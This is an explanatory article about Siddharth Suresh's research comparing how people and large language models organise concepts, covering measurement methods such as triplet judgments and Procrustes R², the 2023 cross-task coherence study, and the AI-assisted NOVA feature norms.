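# Siddharth Suresh and the comparison of human and machine concepts

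## Education, collaborators and career

Siddharth Suresh is a cognitive scientist who studies whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems organise concepts the way people do. He studied computer science in India and then psychology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he did his doctorate with Timothy Rogers, director of the Knowledge and Concepts Lab. Most of his work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text.

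In April 2026, Suresh explained his research question in terms suited to a child in the UW–Madison Department of Psychology's *Graduate Student Spotlight*. He said the word "cat" calls up a "cat file", a bundle of knowledge that includes the facts that cats are furry, have claws, meow and knock things off tables. An AI system has its own cat file, and he studies whether it resembles a person's.

Human concepts are stored in a brain and a machine's in billions of numbers, so researchers cannot compare them directly. They instead compare conceptual structure, the pattern of similarities among a set of concepts, such as lizard being closer to snake than to hammer. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a model, organise the same items in the same way.

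Suresh gave two reasons for comparing human and machine concepts. First, a model that organises concepts such as "cat" as people do lets scientists check their theories of how the brain works. Second, the large systems now in public use sometimes organise concepts as people do and sometimes very differently, and he wants to find out why and whether anyone can bring them closer to human concepts.

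### From computer science to psychology

Suresh earned a Bachelor of Technology in computer science and engineering from PES University, Bengaluru, in 2019, according to *Siddharth Suresh*, an early UW–Madison profile. He traces his change of direction to the summer before his final year there, when he worked in a lab that used insights from the brain to build better AI models of vision. He already loved AI, but that summer he realized that the same tools could help explain how the mind works, and that a better understanding of the mind could in turn improve AI.

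Suresh's first paper was still in computer science. His personal website lists it as a 2020 conference paper with Ranganathan, Mathur, Subramanyam and Barbosa on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things ("a beagle is a dog"). The team proposed a new score function, a rule for rating how plausible a link is, that better handles hierarchies such as beagle, dog, animal. The method works on an embedding, which represents items as points in a space. All his later work also uses embeddings, but their points come from the judgments of people and language models.

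Suresh told the department that he "needed to actually understand the mind" to combine the two fields well, so he went to Madison. He began by studying visual perception with Emily Ward as his adviser. People can judge the average size of the pieces of fruit in a bowl at a glance, without measuring each one. Suresh and Ward investigated whether neural networks trained only to name objects in photographs also compute such summaries, and published an abstract on the question in the *Journal of Vision* in 2021.

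He gradually became more interested in knowledge that vision and language share, and he moved to Rogers's lab. The Knowledge and Concepts Lab's page *Siddharth Suresh* describes him as working both on how people represent concepts and on more robust vision models that draw on human semantic norms. It lists four of his papers from 2023, one on photographs and three on language models.

### Rogers's theory and the people around it

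Most of Suresh's later work addresses a question raised by Rogers's theory. The theory holds that people use one store of conceptual knowledge for many different tasks, and that a separate system selects what each task requires. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* credits this "controlled semantic cognition" framework to Matthew Lambon Ralph, Elizabeth Jefferies, Karalyn Patterson and Rogers, among others.

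*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* explains that the brain's store of knowledge is organized as a hub with spokes. Each spoke is a region that mostly handles one kind of information, such as sight or movement. The hub, towards the front of the temporal lobe, responds to information from any source and connects the spokes. Much of the support comes from patients with brain damage. People with semantic dementia lose knowledge of a thing across all the senses at once, which is consistent with damage to a shared hub. Damage to the control system causes a different pattern of impairment.

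Suresh co-authored *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a study on changing what a model attends to. The paper uses oranges to illustrate how people use different parts of the same knowledge for different tasks. A shopper wondering how many oranges will fit in a basket needs to know their size, while a grocer arranging a shelf needs to know that they are fruit.

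The theory predicts that if a common "core" lies behind behaviour, people should reveal much the same conceptual structure whether they list properties, rate pairs of things or pick the more similar of two options. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, and found that conceptual structure was coherent across tasks in people but not in the models. On his website, Suresh sums up the finding by writing that language models "do not have a conceptual core", a stronger claim than the paper's, which was that a model *may* not have one.

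The theory allows people's answers to change, because the control system exists to change them. Someone asked about size should group things differently from someone asked about kind. A model is therefore not unlike a person just because its answers shift with the instructions. The shift is a problem when the question is still the same in substance.

Kushin Mukherjee co-authored all four of the main studies. He came to Madison with a degree in cognitive science and Japanese from Vassar College. On his early personal page, *Kushin Mukherjee*, he describes using drawings to study how people learn visual concepts and whether machines can learn them too. He received his doctorate in 2025, according to the Knowledge and Concepts Lab's *People* page, and his papers from that year list a Stanford address. Zach Studdiford, a research assistant in the lab, is first author of the steering study and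 of *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which compares 77 models. The second paper credits Suresh and Mukherjee with equal contributions.

Suresh has also joined larger teams on other comparisons of people and language models. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models to rank captions from the *New Yorker* magazine's cartoon contest. They reached 82.4% accuracy, which matched human experts and beat the earlier best of 67%. Further training on the crowd's preferences helped a great deal, while asking the model to adopt a persona barely helped. Suresh is third of nine authors on that paper, and ML Anthology's bibliography *Suresh, Siddharth* lists him sixth of twelve on a 2024 collection of crowd preferences for cartoon captions. Yun-Shiuan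 Chuang, another doctoral student in Rogers's lab, led a separate line of work on groups. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that simulated people built on language models drifted towards the scientifically accurate view, which made them poor stand-ins for a public that resists consensus on climate change. Opinion split only after the researchers wrote confirmation bias into the prompts. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked models for rough estimates, such as how many marbles fit in a cup, and found that the median of many answers from a model is more accurate than a single answer, as it is in human crowds.

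### How the studies measure conceptual structure

The main studies use the same three tools. A toy example with three concepts (lizard, snake and hammer) and invented numbers can show how each tool works.

Feature norms are a table recording which properties people say are true of which concepts. Eleanor Rosch introduced them in the 1970s. Participants see a word and type in as many of its properties as they can, and the researchers pool the answers. A small table might look like this, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

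| | is alive | has scales | has legs | has a handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| snake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is now a string of numbers, so researchers can compare two rows by their cosine. For a table of this kind, the cosine runs from 0 (no property in common) to 1 (identical rows). Lizard has three properties and snake has two, both of which lizard shares, so their cosine is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The cosine for lizard and hammer is 0.

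Feature norms built from the properties people list for a concept are incomplete, because people list only a fraction of what they know. Most participants mention a long neck for giraffes and swans and for little else, yet most will agree, if asked, that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have one too. Asking about every pair of concept and property, which is called feature verification, takes an enormous amount of human labour. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, used language models to fill in such gaps.

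A triplet judgment asks for much less. The participant sees a target and two options (is a lizard more like a snake or a hammer?) and picks one. A single answer gives no distance, only an order: snake is nearer to lizard than hammer is. An algorithm then looks for an arrangement of points that fits thousands of such answers. It assumes that the probability of choosing snake depends on how much farther hammer lies from lizard than snake does:

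Pr(choose snake) = *f*(*D*(lizard, hammer) − *D*(lizard, snake))

Here *D* is the squared distance between two points and *f* is an increasing function with *f*(0) = ½, so two equally distant options are equally likely to be chosen. The algorithm moves the points to make the recorded choices as probable as it can. Researchers hold back some of the answers and check whether the finished embedding predicts them.

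Researchers don't have to ask every possible question. With 46 objects there are 45,540 possible questions (46 targets, each with 990 pairs of options), but the number of answers needed grows only in proportion to *d* × *n* × log *n*, where *n* is the number of items and *d* the number of dimensions. For 46 objects on a two-dimensional map, that product is about 500. In the steering study, Studdiford and colleagues collected 2,500 judgments for each method, roughly five times that number. The task also consists entirely of words, so researchers can ask a person and a language model the same question.

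That leaves two maps, one human and one from a model, whose directions and units mean nothing in themselves. Procrustes R² is the share of variation in one embedding explained by another after the two are rotated, scaled and shifted to fit. The steering study computes it as

R² = 1 − (residual SSE ÷ human SSE)

where SSE stands for a sum of squares. The residual is what remains of the squared gaps between matching points after the best fit, and the human figure measures how spread out the human points were to begin with.

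Suppose the human map is a line with lizard at 0, snake at 1 and hammer at 5. The average position is 2, so the points lie at −2, −1 and 3 from the centre, and their squares add up to 14. A model that puts the three at 10, 12 and 20 has the same relative spacing, so its R² is 1. Another model puts lizard at 0, snake at 2 and hammer at 4. The best fit stretches this line by a quarter and leaves squared differences that add up to 1.5, so R² is 1 − 1.5/14, or about 0.89.

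That is a high score for a model that puts snake exactly halfway between lizard and hammer. A worse model, with lizard at 0, snake at 4 and hammer at 5, puts snake much closer to hammer than to lizard and still scores 0.62. Three points on a line are unusually easy to fit, and the real studies use dozens of concepts. Even there, large divisions, such as living things against tools, dominate the score, so it can stay high while the finer groupings are wrong. Studdiford and colleagues call the measure "maximally generous" and treat it as an upper bound on how well the two maps correspond.

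### The Re-Align workshops

Procrustes R² is one of several measures for comparing two systems' representations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two systems' tables of similarities without fitting one map to the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), common in machine learning, is also unaffected by how each map is rotated. Other methods use regression to predict one system's representations from the other's. Every measure must treat some differences between systems as meaningless, but which differences varies by measure, so two systems can look alike on one and unlike on another.

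This dispute has been a running theme of Re-Align, a series of workshops on representational alignment at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Suresh was one of six organisers in April 2025, when the conference met in Singapore. The organisers acknowledged that year that there was "little consensus" on which measure best identifies similarity between systems, and added a hackathon so that researchers could at least work through the consequences with common methods. Suresh and a fellow organiser, Brian Cheung of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the hackathon in *Hackathon Tutorial* (2025).

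The dispute may not matter much for Suresh's own results. In the 77-model comparison, Studdiford and colleagues found that RSA and CKA scores correlated highly with Procrustes R². But every system in that study answered the same kind of question about the same concepts, and comparisons between a brain scan and the inside of a network lack that shared basis.

The same six organisers ran a second hackathon on 14 August 2025, at a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience. Cheung, Dong and colleagues, in *Representational Alignment (Re³-Align Collaborative Hackathon)*, built it around an old debate about whether intelligent systems converge on the same picture of the world. Blue Teams tried to find or create large and varied sets of models with closely matching representations. Red Teams looked for differences among models similar enough to be expected to match. Both teams can succeed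 at once, because one is free to choose models that agree and the other to look for cases where models differ. The exercise can therefore show how the choice of models and cases affects whether representations match.

The contest had stricter rules in 2026. A Blue entry was a list of 20 vision models, and a Red entry was a list of 1,000 images meant to make models' representations differ. Re-Align scored both with CKA alone. Using a single measure makes a leaderboard possible but leaves aside the debate over which measure to use. Re-Align received only seven submissions and accepted five reports.

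*Representational Alignment (Re⁴-Align)* counted 688 submissions on these topics to ICLR's 2026 conference, up from 443 in 2025 and 303 in 2024. Suresh was again an organiser of the workshop, with Dota Dong and Stephanie Fu. Earlier editions had concentrated on how to measure alignment, while the 2026 edition focused on the question "what can we do with alignment?" One theme was neural control, or when a match between two systems' representations lets researchers intervene on behaviour. The other was whether researchers can steer when and how a model applies its knowledge, which is close to Rogers's division between a store of knowledge and a system that selects from it.

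### Shared concepts and shared values

The better-known meaning of "alignment" in AI is value alignment, which concerns whether a system's goals and conduct accord with what people want or ought to want. Representational alignment concerns only how a system organises what it knows. Either kind can exist without the other. A swindler understands money, trust and old age in much the same way as the victim, and needs that understanding to deceive them. A chess program harms nobody, though it shares hardly any human concepts.

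The 2025 workshop treated representational alignment and value alignment as separate, and listed the effect of the first on the second among its open questions. When Suresh explains his research, he talks about concepts. He wants AI systems to "understand the world more like we do", and doesn't say there what they should aim for. The benefits that Studdiford and colleagues cite in the 77-model paper also concern concepts. Models that organise things as people do tend to learn from fewer examples, cope better with unfamiliar material and make more human-like mistakes. Studdiford and colleagues do suggest that measuring representations could guide the development of "more robustly aligned systems", but this is a hope about engineering and not a finding about values. The cartoon-caption work is closer to value alignment, since "alignment" there meant training a model on what people prefer.

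Shared concepts may well help with values, since an assistant told to avoid harm will do badly if its category of harm differs from everyone else's. But the swindler shows why shared concepts would not be enough.

### The doctorate and the Amazon post

In the April 2026 interview, the department congratulated Suresh on earning his doctorate. He said he most valued the confidence he had gained in those years that he could come up with good questions and had the tools to answer them, and he gave Rogers much of the credit. He also said he would join Amazon's AGI (artificial general intelligence) SF Lab in San Francisco in September as a researcher, building computer-use agents that are "useful and more human-aligned". Such agents operate a computer on someone's behalf, clicking and typing as a person would.

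He did not define "human-aligned" here, but the lab seems to mean something broader than matching concepts. Amazon's *The modern productivity paradox* calls for agents "aligned with human cognition while keeping us in the driver's seat". His doctoral research fits the goal of alignment with human cognition, but his studies of similarity do not address who stays in control.

He had some connection with the lab before his announced start there. The 2026 workshop site gives his affiliations as UW–Madison and the Amazon AGI SF Lab, without stating a role, and lists the lab's Danielle Perszyk as an invited speaker.

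Amazon had founded the lab in December 2024, largely with staff from Adept, a startup that built agents of this type. It closed the lab's San Francisco site two months before Suresh was due to start. AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams* dates the closure to July 2026. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the closure to GeekWire, adding that the company's frontier-model research would continue under Pieter Abbeel and that affected staff could look for other roles at Amazon. It is unclear whether Suresh took up the announced job, in San Francisco or elsewhere.

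## Do concepts stay the same across tasks? The 2023 study

Suresh's most direct test of Rogers's theory began as a poster presented on 29 July 2023 at the Cognitive Science Society's conference (Underline, 2023). In the poster's abstract, *Behavioral estimates of conceptual structure are robust across tasks in humans*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of estimating conceptual structure, in people and in OpenAI's GPT-3. Suresh and colleagues presented the full paper that December at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, adding a third method and two smaller models from Google's FLAN family. All these models are several generations old, so the paper is evidence about early large language models and only indirectly about current ones.

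### Coherence and agreement with people

Most comparisons of people and models use one task and measure how well the answers match. Testing coherence across tasks instead compares a system with itself, by checking whether the same structure underlies its answers to different kinds of question. Suresh and colleagues argue that the stability of this structure lets people understand each other across cultures and centuries. Modern readers can still make sense of Homer because they share many of the concepts that organised his world.

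A model could be perfectly coherent and quite unlike a person if every task produced the same nonhuman arrangement of concepts. It could also match people fairly well on each of two tasks but give inconsistent results across them, because its errors on the two tasks differ. Suppose two sets of similarities from a model each correlate with the human set at 0.9, and so share 81% of their variance with it. The two model sets could still correlate with each other at only 0.62 (0.81 − 0.19), which is 38% of the variance. Agreement with people guarantees coherence only when it is nearly perfect.

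If a language model's conceptual structure depends on the task, researchers who use the model as a stand-in for human participants can infer little from one task about the results of another.

### The experiment

Suresh and colleagues chose 30 concepts, 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, from feature norms that a Belgian group published in 2008. The Belgian group had asked 1,003 Dutch-speaking participants to list properties of 295 animals and artefacts. Four raters then judged whether each property was true of each concept, making hundreds of thousands of judgments. Suresh and colleagues counted a property as true of a concept if at least one rater had said so, and turned the table of judgments into a three-dimensional map.

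They collected the other two sets of human data in English. In 2022, 18 American online workers answered 200 triplet questions each, 3,600 in all. In 2023, ten American workers rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs on a scale from 1 ("extremely dissimilar") to 7 ("extremely similar"). The three human maps therefore differ in task, language and population, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the structure would stay the same despite these differences.

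GPT-3 then did the same tasks. The researchers asked it five times to list the features of each concept, and it produced 580 different properties. Only 786 of the 17,400 cells in the resulting table were filled. The researchers then asked GPT-3 a yes-or-no question about every pair of concept and property ("Are alligators ectothermic?"), including absurd ones, and its answers raised the number of filled cells to 7,845. For the triplets, they used exactly the questions that people had answered. For the ratings, they asked for a single number from 1 to 7 for each pair of concepts.

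The two FLAN models did both the triplet and rating tasks, and some of their answers were strange. Asked whether a shovel is more like an alligator or a spanner, both chose the alligator, while two versions of GPT-3 chose the spanner. When the options were a caiman and a crocodile, one FLAN model answered "Dangerous".

### What they found

The human maps agreed closely. Features and triplets shared 96% of their variance, features and ratings 84%, and triplets and ratings 72%.

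GPT-3's maps fitted the human ones to very different degrees, depending on the task that produced them:

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3 appeared to organise these concepts much as people do when judged only by verified features, but not when judged only by ratings.

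GPT-3's maps from different tasks agreed with one another less than the human maps did. The map from its ratings explained less than half of the variance in either of the other two. The maps from its verified features and its triplets shared 72% of their variance. Suresh and colleagues state that no pair of model maps reached the coherence of the human ones. This is true for the same pair of tasks, where the human figure is 96%, but the lowest figure for any pair of human maps is also 72%.

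They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This brought the models' maps closer to the human ones, but it made only some models more coherent, and none came near human coherence. A prompt can evidently improve a model's match with people on each task without making its maps agree across tasks.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

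The test is easy in one respect, because the thirty concepts come from two very different groups, tools and reptiles, and two maps can agree closely just by separating them. The human maps strongly separated living from nonliving things and, apart from the one based on features, showed little structure inside either group. If the gap between tools and reptiles made up 90% of the spread in each of two maps, the maps would share about 81% of their variance even when one grouped the snakes together and the other scattered them at random.

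The triplets have the same weakness. For any target there are 406 possible pairs of options, and 210 of them pair an item from the target's own group with one from the other group. Someone who knew only that tools differ from reptiles, and guessed on the rest, would be right about 76% of the time. The map built from people's triplets predicted 75% of the answers held back for testing, and GPT-3's map predicted 78%. People aren't perfectly consistent even on the easy questions, so these scores may reflect some finer knowledge, but they aren't evidence of it. The 96% coherence in people therefore mostly reflects one very large distinction, between tools and reptiles, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of concepts might give a different result.

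Each human map also pools the answers of a group, which removes individual quirks. Belgian students supplied the features, and American workers supplied the triplets and ratings. The study does not report how coherent one person would be across the three tasks. GPT-3 had no group to average over, and Suresh and colleagues do not describe collecting repeated ratings of the same pair from it.

The pair ratings are the weakest part of the case. The human map consists mostly of a separation between tools and reptiles, so GPT-3's map, which scored 14% against it, is very unlikely to have separated them clearly. But GPT-3 distinguished the two groups well enough in its triplets and features, so it was most likely just bad at rating similarity on a scale of 1 to 7. People's ratings also agreed less with their other tasks, since the two lower human figures both involve ratings. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025),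 a study of similarity judgments by people and models, notes that people differ in how they use numerical scales, and that researchers turned to triplets as an alternative.

Suresh and colleagues could reply that this is their point. Someone who knows that a shovel resembles a spanner more than it resembles an alligator can also give the two pairs sensible similarity ratings, and GPT-3 could not. They would be right about GPT-3, but this looks more like a failing of one early model than of language models in general. Ogg and colleagues (2024) compared models' similarity ratings for a different set of objects with people's. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.46 and GPT-4's at 0.70.

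However, the conclusion doesn't depend on the ratings alone. The earlier poster compared only two tasks and reached the same conclusion. Without the ratings, the figures are 96% for people and 72% for GPT-3, which is still a real gap but a much smaller one.

### Is there a missing core?

Suresh and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models work. A transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, computes each word's vector as a weighted average of vectors from the surrounding text. The word "lizard" appears among different words in a rating task than in a triplet question, so the network represents it differently. They argue that it is unclear whether any word in such a system has a meaning apart from its context. The model may therefore lack the stable "core" that people have under Rogers's theory, and may reorganise its concepts for each task.

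The premise is right, but the conclusion follows only if context changes the relations between concepts. A concept's position can change with context while its relations to other concepts stay the same, just as passengers on a moving ship can stay the same distance apart.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) took about 1,000 words and placed each in a neutral sentence and then in five others, which drew attention to its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. They recorded how far and in what direction each word's vector moved inside the model. The words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. But the pattern of movement was orderly, and similar enough across models that Hu and colleagues could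 use one model's pattern to predict movements in another well above chance. They suggest that concepts can be both stable and flexible in this way. However, their test for stability compares models with each other, and a pattern that all models share could still differ from task to task within each model.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested stability within one model more closely in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Meta's LLaMA3-70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. The prompt began with worked examples, which the researchers varied in number and content. They then compared the similarities among the model's internal representations from one prompt to the next. With a single example, these similarities correlated at 0.80 with those formed after 120 examples. From 24 examples onwards,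 the correlation was 0.97. Evidently, the model had learned from next-word prediction a set of relations among concepts that hardly depended on the examples in the prompt.

The structure was also fairly similar to that of human concepts. It placed objects in the right broad category 91% of the time. When people had picked the odd one out of three objects, it predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable score is about 68%. Its predictions were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

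This counts against the idea that a transformer cannot have a stable core. It doesn't refute the 2023 finding, because LLaMA3-70B did the same task throughout and only the examples changed. A model may have a stable structure but fail to use it when answering a question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility when they write that language models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation". In Rogers's theory, GPT-3's incoherence could equally come from poor selection or from a missing store. The main 2023 comparison used only answers, which cannot be used to distinguish the two.

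Another possible explanation is that the senses supply the core of human concepts, while a model trained on text has only context to go on. All 30 concepts in the study are concrete objects, which people know by sight and touch as well as by name. Suresh and colleagues concede that, given what the models have missed, a difference in coherence "should not be surprising". *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, reports such a gap after comparing models with human ratings of about 4,442 words.

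But a model that never learned how a lizard's skin feels should lack that knowledge in every task, so its maps could be wrong and still agree with each other. The senses could explain the 2023 result only if they are what keeps human concepts consistent across tasks, and the study included no abstract concepts to test that. Abstract words might well make the models look worse, since Hu and colleagues found that the more concrete a word is, the less its direction of movement departs from the average.

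### Broad categories and fine distinctions

The most relevant later work for the living/nonliving problem is *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026), which tests broad categories and fine distinctions separately. The researchers digitised classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, including ratings of how typical each item is of its category (a robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than most). They then examined how more than 40 models represent the items internally.

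Every model grouped the items into human-like categories well above chance. So did word2vec and GloVe, much older and simpler methods for turning words into vectors, which suggests that broad categories are easy to learn from text. The models did much worse within categories, where most had a correlation below 0.2 with human ratings of typicality. A study limited to tools and reptiles therefore tests mainly broad categorization, which these models do well.

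Shani and colleagues relate the difference to compression. They score any grouping of items by adding two costs:

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × *D*

Here *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits a group label gives about which item is meant, *D* is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group, and *β* sets the weight given to *D*. Dividing the 30 concepts of the 2023 study into tools and reptiles requires one bit, but it leaves snakes and tortoises in one loose group. Giving every concept its own group removes the spread but requires 4.9 bits. On this measure, language models are more efficient than people. Shani and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in human concepts is useful for flexible thinking. This is plausible, but a measure of efficiency cannot establish what the detail is for.

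Their finding also depends on the method used to look inside a model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used descriptions instead of single words and predicted human ratings of items within categories, such as the speed of various animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. At least some models seem to represent fine distinctions, even if these have little effect on the overall distance between two words. Neither team compared a model's answers across different tasks. Shani and colleagues also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 because their method requires access to a model's internals.

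No one appears to have published a rerun of the three-task comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. In 2025 Studdiford and colleagues still cited the 2023 paper for the claim that language models vary with the task. The closest thing to a retest is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), in which a model produces an answer that depends on a concept, such as a rule or a category, and then judges that answer under a related prompt. The score is how often the two uses of the concept agree. This tests a model against itself, but it checks one concept at a time and doesn't estimate the similarities among many.

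So it remains unknown whether current models are as coherent as people across features, triplets and ratings. They may well do better than GPT-3, given how much the ratings had already improved by GPT-4. A convincing rerun would need the same people to do all three tasks, and many more concepts within each domain, so that the difference between living and nonliving things could not produce a high score by itself.

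## Using language models to record what people know about objects

In the 2023 study, GPT-3 came closest to people overall when it answered yes-or-no questions about the properties of things. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers applied that ability to feature norms. Psychologists wanted fuller norms than people had time to produce, and a language model might do the most laborious part.

People list few features for each concept. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) gives an average of 13.4 features per concept for one well-known set of norms and 15.6 for another. The first set covers 541 nouns and 2,526 features, which makes about 1.37 million possible pairs, and people listed only 7,259 of them. Most of the other pairs are false, such as a tiger having wheels, but some are true and missing only because people didn't think to list them, such as a beer bottle having a long neck. *Seeing What Tastes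 Good* (2025) gives the example of norms that list teeth as a feature of tigers but not of cats.

When people list a thing's properties, they leave out those that seem too obvious to mention, which are often the ones it shares with many other things. Hardly anyone lists that a tiger breathes or has DNA, for example, though it shares both properties with every other animal. Norms based only on these lists therefore make things look less alike than people think they are.

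Feature verification would fill these gaps, but the number of concept-feature pairs to check soon becomes unmanageable. Adding concepts also adds features, so doubling the concepts can roughly quadruple the questions. Even the four Belgian raters behind the norms in the 2023 study checked animals only for animal features and artefacts only for artefact features, so they never considered whether a tiger has wheels or a pillow has fur.

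### First attempts with FLAN-T5

In *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023) asked FLAN-T5 XXL whether each of 2,026 features was true of each of the 295 Belgian concepts, 597,670 questions in all. FLAN-T5 XXL is an open model from Google with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

Simple accuracy is a poor score for such a task. Most pairs are false, so a model that always answered "false" would be right nearly every time. The researchers instead used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone tells true from false:

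d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true pairs the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false pairs it accepts. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a model accepts 84% of true pairs and 2% of false ones. Then *z*(0.84) is 0.994 and *z*(0.02) is −2.054, so their difference, d′, is about 3.05. If the model accepted 16% of false pairs, d′ would fall to about 2. A model that accepts true and false pairs at the same rate scores 0.

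FLAN-T5 scored 2.11 overall and only 1.48 on animals. It missed 20% to 30% of the properties that all four raters had accepted, such as a horse having eyes. Suresh and colleagues also list its answer that a rooster doesn't lay eggs as a clear failure, but that answer is correct.

Some of FLAN-T5's "false alarms" look more like gaps in the human data. For example, the model answered that a dog can become dirty, but the human norms counted this as false. The scoring rule contributed to this, because a feature counted as true only if all four raters had accepted it. If only three accepted it, a "yes" from the model counted as a false alarm.

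The researchers then used the human-verified and machine-verified tables to predict people's triplet judgments. The two tables did equally well when one option was much closer to the target than the other. The human table did better when both options were close to the target, and the machine table did better when both were distant. A table combining the two did well in both cases. FLAN-T5 had an advantage on the distant comparisons because it had answered questions about animals and artefacts that the raters never saw.

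Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers (2023), in *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing*, tried to correct a model's mistakes with a smaller amount of human data. Their method relies on the fact that certain features tend to occur together. Things with feathers, for example, usually have beaks and lay eggs. The method first finds about ten such patterns in a table of human data, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table into a few underlying patterns. FLAN-T5 then answers the feature questions for a new concept, a regression finds the mix of patterns that best fits its answers, and the method rebuilds the concept's whole row from that mix. If FLAN-T5 gives a new bird feathers and wings but no eyes, the rebuilt row will probably have eyes.

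This raised d′ for both animals and tools, and it still helped when the researchers withheld up to 70% of the human data. The gains were much larger for animals, where FLAN-T5 had been weaker. Because the method makes each new concept resemble familiar ones, it will tend to remove real exceptions, such as a bird that cannot fly, along with errors.

### Features, categories and photographs

A table of features can also be used for training. In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh, Huang and colleagues (2024) used one to compare two theories of the ventral visual stream, the part of the brain that identifies what we see. The first theory is that the stream's function is to sort objects into categories, and the second is that it produces a more general representation, which people can use to describe an object, act on it or draw conclusions about it.

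The researchers trained two copies of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on 330,000 photographs from 86 categories. One copy learned to name the category, and the other learned to produce all the features that the Belgian norms list for it. The two networks organised the images very differently. The feature-trained network more closely matched the similarities people saw among the images and better predicted their triplet judgments.

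Suresh and colleagues take this as support for the second theory, but the support is weaker than it looks because the two networks received different information. A list of features indicates that a lizard is more like a snake than a hammer, since lizards and snakes share many features, while a category label does not. The feature-trained network therefore learned from data that already contained much of the human similarity structure. The experiment shows that a network can learn this structure from photographs and that training on labels alone recovers less of it, but it doesn't establish what the brain's visual system is for.

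The researchers had only 86 categories because they needed ones that appeared in both the Belgian norms and Ecoset, a collection of photographs with 565 categories. Their next set of norms covered all 565.

### How the researchers built NOVA

That set is NOVA, short for "Norms Optimized Via AI". Suresh and Mukherjee are joint first authors of the paper, which they wrote with Rogers and four others. A journal version appeared in *Topics in Cognitive Science* in April 2026. The Cognitive Science Society's *Conference awards* page lists the two as winners of the 2025 Computational Modeling Prize in Applied Cognition, worth $1,000. The society doesn't name the winning paper, but Mukherjee identifies it as NOVA on his homepage. He also says NOVA won the Best Paper Award at a 2025 ICLR workshop on human–AI alignment, where it was presented as a talk.

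Suresh and colleagues began with 786 concrete objects. These included the Ecoset categories, items from older norms, broad terms such as "animal" and "vehicle", and specific ones such as "robin" and "trout". Fifty online workers each listed as many features as they could for up to 75 of the words, which produced about 25,000 different phrases. The researchers then used GPT-3 to find phrases that meant nearly the same thing and merged them. For example, they merged "is furry" with "feels furry" but kept "is hairy" separate. This left about 20,000 features, from which they kept a random sample of 8,189.

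With 786 concepts, that makes 6,436,554 pairs. To find out which models could judge them as people do, the researchers collected at least five judgments on each of 10,545 sampled pairs from 556 online workers. Workers earned $1.40 for a session of about 110 judgments. At that rate, getting five human judgments on every pair would have taken nearly 300,000 sessions and cost about $400,000.

People disagreed on about 40% of the sampled pairs. The researchers set these aside, because either answer would have matched somebody's, and scored the models on the 6,122 pairs with unanimous answers. They tested seven open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without two worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o with examples did best. FLAN-T5 came second, ahead of GPT-4o without examples and newer open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. This fits an earlier result in *Language Models Hallucinate, but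 May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023), where FLAN-T5 of the same size was the best fact-checker overall.

FLAN-T5's main fault was answering "true" too readily. GPT-4o was more accurate, but asking it millions of questions would have been very expensive. The researchers therefore had FLAN-T5 judge every pair that no participant had listed, and had GPT-4o recheck only the "true" answers. A feature entered the table if both models accepted it. In the trial on unanimous pairs, this combination did better than GPT-4o alone, with a d′ above 3. FLAN-T5 answered "true" for 534,010 pairs, so GPT-4o had to check only about 8% of the total.

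### A much fuller table

The average number of features per concept rose from about 20 to about 700. The share of features true of just one concept, which cannot make any two concepts look alike, fell from 78% in the human-only table to 5% in NOVA.

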